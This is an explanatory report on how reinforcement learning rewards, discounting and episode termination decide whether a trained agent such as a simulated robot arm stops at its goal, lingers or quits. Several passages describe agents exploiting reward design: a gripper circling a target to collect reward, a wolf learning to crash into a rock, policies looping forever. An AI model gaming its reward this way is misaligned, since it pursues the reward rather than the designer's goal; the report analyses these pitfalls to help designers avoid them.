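# Ending an episode at success or paying for more: how reinforcement learning rewards decide whether a policy stops at the goal

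## How an episode ends and how its rewards are added up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A human designer usually writes the rule that produces the rewards. When a task has a goal, such as leaving a maze or putting a part in a bin, the designer has to decide what to reward and when a run of the task is over. One option is to give a single reward on success and end the run there. Another is to let the run continue and give a reward at every step for being close, quick or accurate. These decisions have a large effect on what the trained agent does when it gets to the goal.

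Our example is a robot arm with two links that moves in a plane. Its task is to bring its fingertip within 2 cm of a target, a distance we call the success threshold. Researchers have used simulated arms of this kind, under the name Reacher, as a test problem for years, and have rewarded them in several quite different ways.

### States, rewards and the return

At each time step $t$, the arm is in a state $s_t$, a list of numbers that should contain everything relevant to what happens next. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the state contains the fingertip's position and velocity, and the distance and direction to the target. It has to include velocity because an arm at rest on the target and an arm passing over it at full speed are in the same place now but will be in different places at the next step. The agent then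 picks an action $a_t$, here the torques on the two joints. It does so using the policy, written $\pi$, which is the rule that turns states into actions and the part that training changes. The environment responds with a reward $r_t$ and the next state.

One run of the task, from a starting state to an ending, is an episode. Training aims at a high total over the episode, and this total is the return:

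$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives 19 steps from now adds about 0.83 to the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end (a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$) and puts more weight on rewards that come soon. He also interprets a discount factor of 0.99 as assuming a 1% chance, at every step, that the interaction is about to end. If episodes are sure to finish, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$ and add the rewards up without discounting.

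The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows policy $\pi$. A state 10 cm from the target has a different value under a policy that moves straight there than under one that moves erratically.

### Termination, truncation and the absorbing state

An episode that ends can be treated mathematically as one that continues forever. The usual method is to add an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of zero. When the arm finishes, the model moves it into this state. If the arm receives −1 three times and then finishes, the rewards are −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and the return is the same whether one adds up the first three or all of them. The same formula for the return therefore works for tasks that finish and tasks that do not.

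The device also shows that the future after finishing is worth exactly zero, which is good or bad only compared with the rewards for continuing. Finishing raises an arm's total reward if it would otherwise get −1 at every step, and lowers it if it would otherwise get +1.

In practice, experimenters also cut runs short. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for such tasks, distinguishes this kind of ending, called truncation, from termination. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, usually success or failure. No reward can follow it, so the value after it is zero. Truncation comes from outside the task, typically from a time limit, and the task could have continued.

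The distinction matters because many learning algorithms update their estimates before the whole return is known. In place of the return, they use $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the reward just observed plus the discounted value they currently estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping. The algorithm keeps the estimated value after a truncation but drops it after a termination, leaving only $r_t$. Suppose the arm receives +1 per step while its fingertip is in the target, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the episode reaches its time limit while the arm is holding still there. If the software records a truncation, an accurate learner values that last step at $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. If it records a termination, the value is 1.

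*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used set of simulated control problems in which the environment returns a discount factor with each step. On the last step, a discount of 0 marks a true terminal state, while a discount of 1 means the run was cut off. Nearly all the tasks end by being cut off. The agent is supposed to behave as if the task went on indefinitely, and the limit of 1,000 steps is there for measuring a score.

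A time limit need not end the episode. In one of the set-ups that Vasan and colleagues use, an arm that runs out of time goes back to a new starting position while the target stays where it was, and rewards keep adding up. In their example, the arm gets −1 per step and a further −20 for each reset, with a time limit of 100 steps. If it times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps, the episode's return is −385.

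### Four ways to pay the arm

Let $d_t$ be the distance in centimetres between the fingertip and the centre of the target after step $t$.

**Success-only reward.** The arm gets $r_t = 1$ on the step that brings $d_t$ to 2 or less, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. The designer hopes to specify only what counts as success and leave the method to the agent. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses a reward of this sort with the stated aim of reaching the goal in as few steps as possible. The reward is the same whether success comes early or late, so only discounting makes faster success worth more.

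**Minimum-time formulation.** The arm gets $r_t = -1$ at every step, and the episode ends when $d_t \le 2$. The designer wants the arm to arrive as fast as possible. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps taken, so arriving sooner gives a higher return.

Current work on real robots uses this second design, usually with an added penalty for failure. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot model that works from camera images and a written command. Its reward is −1 per step, 0 on a successful last step and a large negative constant on a failed one. For successful episodes, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left until the task is done. This measure applies to both folding laundry and making coffee, but the researchers rescale it because tasks differ so much in length. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the same scheme for a humanoid robot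 in shops, with a failure penalty of 80.

**Distance reward.** The arm gets $r_t = -d_t$ at every step of a fixed-length episode, which continues even if the arm reaches the target. This reward is dense, meaning that it arrives at every step and varies with how well the agent is doing. The designer hopes the arm will learn faster, because every small movement toward the target immediately raises the reward.

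The standard Reacher environment in Gymnasium has one reward term for closeness to the target and another for control. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, its episodes never terminate but are truncated after 50 steps by default. In *Continual Domain Randomization* (2024), a reaching arm is also penalized at every step for its distance from the target, but the episode can end early if the arm hits the floor or a joint limit. The arm then receives a penalty equal to its current distance multiplied by the number of steps remaining, presumably so that it can't avoid further penalties by crashing.

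With an **in-target reward**, the arm gets $r_t = 1$ for every step on which $d_t \le 2$ and 0 otherwise, and the episode again lasts a fixed time. The designer hopes the arm will reach the target soon and stay there. Tassa and colleagues use this reward for their Reacher task, so a perfect score over 1,000 steps is close to 1,000, reduced only by the steps the arm takes to reach the target.

Vasan and colleagues also test a "guiding reward" that combines these, with a distance penalty outside the target and +1 for each step inside it.

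### Which of these makes the arm stop?

The rest of this report examines which of these rewards makes the trained arm stop at the goal and which keeps it working past the goal. To illustrate the difference, the table gives the undiscounted return for four ways of behaving. It assumes an idealised arm that starts 22 cm from the centre of the target, travels in a straight line and can stop instantly. Where the episode does not terminate, it lasts 50 steps.

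| Behaviour | Success-only | Minimum-time | Distance | In-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the target at step 20 and sweeps on through | 1 | −20 | −637 | 5 |
| Enters at step 20 and holds at the edge | 1 | −20 | −290 | 31 |
| Enters at step 20, moves on to the centre and holds | 1 | −20 | −231 | 31 |
| Enters at step 10, at twice the speed, and holds at the edge | 1 | −10 | −190 | 41 |

The success-only and minimum-time columns are the same in the first three rows because the episode ends at step 20, so nothing the arm might do afterwards counts. The in-target reward differs between staying and leaving, but it is the same at the edge and the centre. Only the distance reward increases over the last 2 cm, so an arm that has already met the designer's threshold for success can still gain another 59 points by centring itself. The success-only reward does not depend on speed because $\gamma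 = 1$.

A return ranks behaviours, but training may not find the highest-ranked one, and the designer may not have foreseen what it looks like. In early experiments for *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018), a gripper that was rewarded at each step for being close to the target circled it without ever reaching it, and collected a large reward as it did so.

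The episode ending, the arm stopping, and the reward no longer rising are also separate events that can occur in any combination, though they are easy to confuse.

An episode can end while the arm is still moving. Under the plain minimum-time formulation, the simulator resets as soon as the fingertip crosses the 2 cm line, whatever its speed. Towers and colleagues give the similar example of a racing car that has to finish a set number of laps. If the race terminates at the finish line, it does not matter that the car was about to hit a wall, because the crash is never simulated. A designer who wants the arm at rest therefore has to make rest a condition for ending the episode. Vasan and colleagues end the episode only when the fingertip is in the target at near-zero velocity, and *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) requires both a small distance and low joint speeds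 before its version of the task counts as finished.

The policy can also stop the arm while the episode continues, by issuing whatever torques keep the fingertip in place at each step. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for robots of different shapes, uses both arrangements and gives reasons for each. When the task is to push a block over a line, the episode ends as soon as the block is across, because success is easy to detect and further steps are unnecessary. When the task is to reach a point, the episode runs for a fixed time, because an arm that reaches the point accurately often still has some velocity and cannot stop at once. The extra steps encourage the policy to learn to stay at the target rather than touch it and drift off.

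Finally, a reward that has stopped rising implies neither of the other two. Many tasks in the *DeepMind Control Suite* use a function that gives a reward of 1 anywhere inside a chosen range, so doing better within the range adds nothing. The designer can also have the function give gradually smaller rewards outside the range. In one task, a simulated cheetah gets a reward proportional to its forward speed up to 10 metres per second, and running faster than that adds no more. The cheetah still has to keep running, because it is rewarded at every step for its speed at that step and gets nothing for standing still.

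## How discounting turns a success reward into a preference for speed

If the arm earns its success-only reward on step $n$, then $n-1$ steps without reward come first, and each of them multiplies the final payment of 1 by $\gamma$. The return is therefore

$$G = \gamma^{\,n-1}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that enters the target on step 10 earns 0.914, while one that enters on step 20 earns 0.826. At $\gamma = 1$, both earn 1, so there is no incentive to reach the target sooner.

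In a deterministic environment, routes rank from shortest to longest under any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (a per-step penalty ranks them the same way, as the next section explains). Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, prove that a policy that always takes the highest-value action in this setting follows the shortest path to the goal. The value of a state also gives its distance from the goal in steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0.904 means that the arm will arrive on its eleventh step. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* uses values this way to estimate the number of steps to the goal from each state on a demonstrated route.

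At $\gamma = 1$ the value of a state is the probability of success. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) calls this criterion MAXPROB and uses it to find dead ends, which are states from which no policy can reach the goal. The criterion is much less useful for choosing actions. If the arm can reach the target from every state, then every state has an optimal value of 1, and a step away from the target is as good as a step toward it. The arm could delay its arrival forever without any single step counting as a mistake, like the chess programs that delay a won game.

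### The price of a risky shortcut

Once success is uncertain, $\gamma$ does more than break ties. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a success-only reward as

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,\tau-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the step on which the episode ends and the last factor is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose that the arm can take a direct route past an obstacle, which needs 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, or a detour that needs 30 steps and always succeeds.

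| Route | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, succeeds 90% of the time | 0.822 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| 30 steps, always succeeds | 0.747 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

The best policy takes the risky route at $\gamma = 0.99$ and the detour at $\gamma = 0.999$. The two routes in the table are equally good at a $\gamma$ of about 0.9947. In general, a shortcut that saves $k$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$ beats a sure route when $p > \gamma^k$. To save 20 steps, an arm trained at $\gamma = 0.99$ should accept a failure risk of up to 18%, while one trained at 0.999 should accept at most 2%. A designer who leaves $\gamma$ at a default of 0.99 has set how much risk the policy should take to save time, probably without meaning to.

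The designer can also change the reward for failure. If a collision on step 10 gives −1 instead of 0, the shortcut's value at $\gamma = 0.99$ drops to 0.731, and the detour has the higher value.

Discounting also favours variable arrival times over a fixed one with the same average. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a route that takes either 1 step or 59, with equal probability, is worth 0.779, while a route that always takes 30 is worth 0.747. The value $\gamma^{n-1}$ falls fastest over the first steps, so arriving 29 steps early gains more than arriving 29 steps late loses.

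How close to 1 does $\gamma$ have to be for reliability to come first? Ayoub and colleagues approximate the value, for $\gamma$ near 1, as

$$V \approx p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and $L$ is the average length of a successful episode. Length enters only through the small weight $1-\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, a difference in $p$ outweighs any saving in steps, and length only decides between equally reliable policies. They prove that with a finite set of policies and a limit on episode length, there is always some threshold below 1 above which the best policy has the highest success rate and, among the policies that share that rate, the shortest successful episodes. This threshold is known as the Blackwell discount factor. For the choice between our two routes, it is the 0.9947 calculated above. It moves closer to 1 as the shortcut becomes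 more reliable, because the arm then has less to lose by taking it.

Ayoub and colleagues tested the idea on language models that solve mathematics problems. Each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, and a correct final answer earns the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, discounting cut the average response of one model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On MATH, a harder set, the average fell from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy dropped by a quarter of a percentage point.

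These results do not show that discounting preserves accuracy in general. The researchers tried several values of $\gamma$ and, among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, reported the one with the shortest responses. In a separate test on a smaller model, lowering $\gamma$ further kept shortening responses but could reduce accuracy. The researchers also found it best not to discount the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point, and the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

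In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed and much lower discount factor hurt performance more. They trained language models of three sizes to carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others, with each round of tool use counting as a step. Training at $\gamma = 0.95$ instead of $\gamma = 1$ reduced the share of tasks completed from 72% to 68% for the smallest model, from 78% to 68% for the middle one and from 79% to 65% for the largest. The losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more rounds. With discounting, the two smaller models also finished in 9% and 20% fewer rounds than the same models trained by a standard undiscounted method.

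Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". Their training method compares several attempts at the same task, and when all of them succeed, discounting almost always gives the most credit to the shortest. The direction of the result is unsurprising, since at $\gamma = 0.95$ it would be worth accepting a 64% risk of failure to finish 20 steps sooner. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because each is an average of three training runs, and the gap for the smallest model is not much larger than the variation between runs. The reward also included rewards for partial progress, so this was not a pure test of a success-only reward.

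### What happens to distant goals

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 20 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A reward that far away keeps a little over a third of its weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, success on step 500 is worth only 0.0066, and success on step 1,000 is worth only 0.00004.

Despite its name, the horizon doesn't cut off the rewards beyond it. A value of 0.0066 is still better than 0, so if success is the only reward, an exactly computed policy heads for the goal however far away it is. But if there were also a reward of 0.01 for giving up on the first step, the policy would give up rather than head for a goal 500 steps away.

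*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example of this kind with costs in place of rewards. Six states stand in a row, and the agent must travel from one end to a goal at the other. The five moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying away from the goal costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 and the cost of staying away is infinite. With discounting, staying away costs only $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is 10, while the trip costs 11.4, so the best policy cycles and never reaches the goal. The trip costs less only when $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.916.

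A low $\gamma$ can also make a distant goal hard to learn even when the best policy is to go there. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) studied a chain of 50 states in which moving left is always best, whatever the value of $\gamma$. A learner that stored a separate value for every state found this policy at every $\gamma$ tested. Learners whose neighbouring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, failed once $\gamma$ fell below some threshold, and more sharing raised the threshold.

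Van Seijen and colleagues attribute the poor performance of low discount factors to how much the difference in value between good and bad actions varies across states, rather than to how small it is. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 made the differences 100 times larger but hardly changed performance. In a simple chain with a reward of 1 at one end, a step toward the goal from $n$ steps away is better than a step back by $\gamma^{n-1}(1-\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.8$, this advantage is about 56,000 times smaller at 50 steps from the goal than right next to it. At 0.99, it is only 1.6 times smaller. An approximation error that does no harm near the goal can therefore reverse the choice of action far from it. When the learner worked with logarithms of the values, which evens out the differences, low discount factors performed much better.

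### A loop that beats finishing

In the row of six states, a higher $\gamma$ solves the problem. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where no $\gamma$ below 1 seems high enough.

Their problem has two ordinary states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a terminal state, $s_3$. From $s_1$ the agent can stay where it is or move to $s_2$, and either choice gives −1. From $s_2$ it can finish by moving to $s_3$, which gives −1, or go back to $s_1$, which gives a reward equal to $\gamma$. An agent that starts in $s_1$ and finishes as soon as it can has a discounted return of

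$$-1 - \gamma.$$

If it goes back and forth between $s_1$ and $s_2$ forever, its discounted return is

$$-1 + \gamma^2 - \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 - \gamma^4 + \dots = -1.$$

The loop has a higher discounted return than finishing for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each reward for going back comes one step before the next −1, and that one step of discounting makes the two cancel. Without discounting, each lap adds $-1+\gamma$, which is negative. The policy with the best discounted return therefore has the worst possible undiscounted total, which falls without limit, while finishing gives a total of −2.

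At $\gamma = 0.99$, each lap lowers the agent's total by only 0.01, so it takes 200 laps, or 400 steps, for the total to be as bad as if the agent had finished. An experimenter who cuts episodes off after 100 steps would see a higher total from the looping policy and might conclude that training had gone well.

The example is weaker than it looks, however, because one of the rewards is itself set to $\gamma$, so each discount factor is tested on a different problem. If we fix that reward at 0.99 and raise only the learner's discount factor to 0.999, the loop is worth −5.5 and finishing is worth −2.0, so the best policy finishes. For any one of these problems, a high enough $\gamma$ works. Yin and colleagues do show that no $\gamma$ below 1 works for every problem, and a designer who doesn't know what loops a task contains can't tell in advance how high $\gamma$ must be.

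### Changing the value of the terminal state

Yin and colleagues tune the value that the algorithm assigns to the terminal state, which is normally zero, and leave $\gamma$ unchanged. In the three-state problem, any terminal value above $1/\gamma$ makes the best policy finish. With a terminal value of $2/\gamma$, finishing from $s_2$ is worth $-1 + \gamma \times 2/\gamma = 1$, while looping from there is still worth 0. For the algorithm, this is the same as adding 2 to the reward on the last step, so the remedy is a success bonus in another form. The designer's own measure, the undiscounted total of the original rewards, does not include the bonus.

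For tasks with the same reward $r$ at every step and no randomness, they derive an exact condition. An agent that never finishes has a discounted return of $r/(1-\gamma)$, and the terminal value $V_T$ has to lie on the correct side of that number:

- If $r$ is positive, so that longer episodes have higher totals, $V_T$ must be below $r/(1-\gamma)$.
- If $r$ is negative, so that shorter episodes have higher totals, $V_T$ must be above $r/(1-\gamma)$.

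On the correct side, the discounted return ranks policies in the same order as the undiscounted total, but on the wrong side it reverses that order.

They checked this on two standard simulated tasks, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 500 steps. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets +1 per step until the pole falls, so the threshold is 100. With the usual terminal value of zero, an agent trained with the A2C algorithm kept the pole up for all 500 steps. With a terminal value of 100.1, it let the pole fall within ten steps. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link pendulum and gets −1 per step until it succeeds, so the threshold is −100. The agent succeeded in under 100 steps with a terminal value of zero, but kept going until the time limit with −100.1.

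A terminal value of zero is on the correct side of the threshold in both tasks, and always is when the reward is constant. A designer who gives only a reward of −1 per step therefore doesn't need to tune the terminal value. Tuning matters when rewards vary, but the guarantees are then much weaker. If all rewards are negative but unequal, Yin and colleagues prove only that a large enough terminal value keeps the discounted optimum from being the worst policy. That value can be very large, and their formula gives more than 2,000 for a ten-state test problem with rewards between −20 and −0.1.

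### Does γ belong to the task or to the algorithm?

So far we have treated $\gamma$ as something the designer chooses. Researchers disagree about what the choice is supposed to represent.

One view is that $\gamma$ describes the task. Murphy, for example, reads $1-\gamma$ as the chance at each step that the interaction ends. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) gives the same reading, with a "cemetery" state that the agent enters when this happens. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) extends the idea to other patterns of risk over time, each with its own discount function. If the risk is real, the exchange rate in our two-route example makes sense. An arm with a 1% chance of breaking down at every step has an 18% chance of breaking down over 20 steps, so it should accept up to an 18% risk to avoid those steps.

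*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists usually treat the discount factor $\gamma$ as a basic fact about a person's preference between present and future consumption, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) tries to justify the economists' view for artificial agents. From seven axioms of rational choice over time, he derives a form of discounting that can vary with the state and the action. The factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run. His argument supports treating discounting as part of the task, but gives no particular support to a constant 0.99.

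The other view is that the designer cares about an undiscounted total, such as the number of successes or the score in a game, and uses $\gamma$ only because it makes learning easier. Van Seijen and colleagues take this position and measure how much of the true objective is lost when an agent perfectly optimises the discounted one. In three small grid tasks with a 12-step limit, the best $\gamma$ was high in one, low in another and intermediate in the third. The third task involves the same trade-off as our two routes, because wind may blow the agent into a penalty and taking a longer way round reduces that risk.

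*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, says that the discount factor $\gamma$ should ideally come from the task, but that values below 1 make deep reinforcement learning noticeably more stable even when the objective has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains an agent to adjust another algorithm's settings while that algorithm runs, reports that higher discount factors helped with long tasks but made learning less stable.

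The recent work on language models does not settle whether discounting is part of the task or part of the algorithm. Ma and colleagues see no need to discount, because their episodes have a fixed maximum number of rounds and the return is finite anyway. Ayoub and colleagues want shorter responses, which makes speed part of the task, but they choose $\gamma$ by trial and error, as one would tune an algorithm.

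With a success-only reward, $\gamma$ determines how much risk the trained policy should take to save time. A designer who lowers it only to stabilise training therefore also changes which policy is best.

Some methods separate the two roles. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* keeps one discount factor for the task and trains with a second, which starts at 0 and rises until it equals the first. This depends on extra rewards that guide the agent from the beginning, because with a success reward alone, an agent trained at $\gamma = 0$ would learn only about the last step.

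Another option is to leave success out of the discounting. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) makes reaching the target a constraint and discounts only the costs along the way. In its simulation, a vehicle must cross regions where an adversary may attack, and the shortest route runs through the most dangerous ones. When the reward for arriving was discounted instead, the vehicle aimed to reach the target as quickly as possible, although its mission didn't call for speed.

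## How per-step rewards and penalties make an agent linger, finish or quit

An agent rewarded only for success gains nothing by waiting. A reward or penalty on every step gives the steps before the ending a value of their own, so whether the best policy finishes depends on how that value compares with the value of being done.

### The stopping condition

Suppose the arm is one step away from the target. It can enter now, which gives a bonus $B$ and ends the episode, or it can hold back for a step, collect a reward $r$, and then enter. Entering now is worth $B$ and waiting is worth $r + \gamma B$, so the arm should enter now only if

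$$B > \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is what the arm would collect by never finishing at all. Longer waits lead to the same condition. An arm that waits $k$ steps before entering has a return of

$$(1-\gamma^k)\,\frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k B,$$

which is a weighted average of waiting forever and finishing now, and so always lies between the two. The best policy either finishes at once or never does.

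At $r = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus has to exceed 50. If it is only 40, entering now is worth 40, entering after 100 steps is worth about 46, and staying out for good is worth 50. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the bonus has to exceed 500. Without discounting, every further step adds 0.5 and delaying the bonus doesn't reduce it, so no bonus is large enough to outweigh a positive $r$. If there is a time limit and the arm can observe the clock, it does best to collect $r$ until the last step and then enter for the bonus. A higher $\gamma$ helped with risky shortcuts and distant goals, but here it makes the problem worse.

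The reward $r$ can encourage waiting even if the designer didn't intend it to. For example, if an arm receives $r$ for being close to the target but stops receiving it on entering the target, the arm can end up hovering just outside the tolerance.

When $r$ is negative, the condition is easy to meet. At −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is −100, so finishing is better than waiting even with no bonus or with a penalty of 99 for finishing. Yin and colleagues' condition on the terminal value has the same threshold.

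### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same constant $b$ to every reward doesn't change which action is best if episodes never end or all have the same fixed length. In the first case, the constant adds $b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = b/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every action, so their ranking stays the same. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to show that a constant shift is safe.

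It is not safe when the agent controls how long the episode lasts. Over $n$ steps, the constant adds

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

which depends on $n$. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. The table shows what happens to the minimum-time arm at $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Reward per step | Arrives on step 10 | Arrives on step 20 | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
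| −1 | −9.6 | −18.2 | −100 |
| 0, after adding 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5, after adding 1.5 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 50 |

Adding 1.5 to the reward for every step of the task makes the best policy avoid the target permanently, because the absorbing state after the episode ends still gives zero. If the designer also added 1.5 to every step in the absorbing state, all three columns would rise by 150 and their order would not change.

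*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises its expected reward. The agent's model of the environment can leave some probability that nothing further happens, which the paper treats as death, with an implicit reward of zero. If all other rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death, and if they are all negative, it seeks such actions out. Shifting the range of rewards is enough to reverse this behaviour, unless the designer adds an explicit death state and shifts its reward too.

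The constant can also arise by accident when a method learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it explains those choices. The data therefore don't determine the constant, which can make ending the episode desirable or undesirable in tasks of varying length. One solution is to include the absorbing state in the training data with its reward fixed at zero, which gives the other rewards a reference point. Many researchers instead make all episodes the same length, and the paper suggests that this problem may be part of the reason.

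A designer who still wants to add a constant can do so safely through potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each reward for a chosen function $\Phi$ of the state. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the classical proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged is for tasks that continue forever. When episodes end, the potential remaining at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, which designers usually ensure by setting $\Phi = 0$ in every terminal state.

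Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the potential $\Phi$ is $-100$ in every state except the terminal one, where it is 0. Each ordinary step then gets an extra $-99 + 100 = 1$, and the last step gets an extra 100. The discounted total of these extra rewards is 100 however long the episode lasts. A survival bonus of 1 per step is therefore harmless if finishing earns an extra 100, because stopping and continuing then add the same amount. If the designer forgets to set the terminal potential to 0, the last step also gets only 1, and the extra reward is a plain survival bonus again.

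### A penalty on every step or a reward for success

The minimum-time formulation may look like a stronger push to hurry than a discounted reward for success. If the goal is the only terminal state, though, the two rank policies identically. Let the agent reach the goal on step $n$. The success-only return is $S = \gamma^{n-1}$, and the return at −1 per step is

$$P = -(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma S - 1}{1-\gamma}.$$

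An agent that never arrives has $S = 0$ and $P = -1/(1-\gamma)$, which fits the same formula. So for a given $\gamma$, $P$ is $S$ multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The same relation holds between their averages when the arrival time is random or arrival is uncertain, so the policy with the higher expected $S$ also has the higher expected $P$.

The equivalence also holds for attitudes to risk. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the step penalty also favours the route that takes either 1 step or 59 over the one that always takes 30, with returns of −22.9 and −26.0. Making the penalty ten times larger only multiplies $P$ by ten, so the ranking of the routes stays the same. Adding a success bonus doesn't change the ranking either. To make the best policy more or less hasty, a designer has to change $\gamma$.

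At $\gamma = 1$, the two rewards can rank policies differently, because the success reward depends only on the probability of arriving and the step penalty only on the average number of steps. If two arms always arrive, only the step penalty favours the faster one. But suppose one policy gets stuck forever 1% of the time and another 10% of the time. Their success returns are 0.99 and 0.90, while the step penalty gives both an expected return of minus infinity.

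Two rewards with the same best policy can still differ in how quickly an agent learns it. Many algorithms start with value estimates near zero. If every reward is negative, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than zero, so the agent explores untried actions, which still look better. Sun and colleagues show that adding a negative constant to the reward has the same effect as starting with optimistic estimates, while adding a positive constant makes the agent stick to what it has already tried. In a grid maze with a reward of 1 at the far corner, the agent learned faster with a negative shift than with a standard method that gives bonuses for rarely visited states. This may partly explain why robot experiments such as those of Vasan and colleagues use the −1 reward.

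### When quitting beats trying

The proof relied on the goal being the only way an episode could end. Real tasks often have other events that may end it, such as the arm hitting a joint limit or a walking robot falling.

Suppose there is no discounting, the arm gets −1 per step and a bonus of 20 at the goal, and the goal is 30 steps away. Reaching the goal gives a return of $20 - 30 = -10$. If the arm can instead end the episode by crashing after 3 steps, with no penalty for the crash, its return is −3, so the best policy is to crash. To prevent this, the penalty for crashing must be greater than 7.

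More generally, let the goal be $n$ steps away and the nearest crash $m$ steps away, and let $F$ be the cost of failure. Going for the goal is better when

$$B + F > n - m.$$

For an arm that is sure to succeed, a larger bonus and a larger failure cost therefore work equally well, and together they must outweigh the penalties for the 27 steps that crashing saves. Discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$ raises the required failure cost from 7 to about 8.3, mainly because the bonus comes later than the crash.

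A success-only reward doesn't have this problem. Crashing gives 0, which is never more than the value of trying.

A failure penalty high enough to keep a skilled agent from quitting can be too low for an agent early in training. If the arm succeeds only with probability $p$, and otherwise fails on step 30, the condition becomes $p(B+F) > n-m$. At $p = 0.5$, the failure penalty has to exceed 34. An agent early in training rarely succeeds, so quitting can be the better choice at its current skill level, even though the best policy overall is to go for the goal.

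Something like this seems to have happened in a simple game of wolves and sheep. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, the wolf got +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second. Over the first 20,000 rounds of training, it got worse at catching sheep and learned to run into the rock, which killed it.

The penalty for hitting the rock equals the time penalty for ten seconds of chasing. A 20-second chase brings a time penalty of 2, so it beats hitting the rock straight away only if the wolf catches a sheep more than 10% of the time. One of the designers blamed the short training, and after more rounds the wolf did learn to catch sheep. Assuming the rewards stayed the same, hunting was the better strategy all along, but only for a wolf that could catch sheep often enough. The evidence is thin because the newsletter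 relays a news article and gives no success rates.

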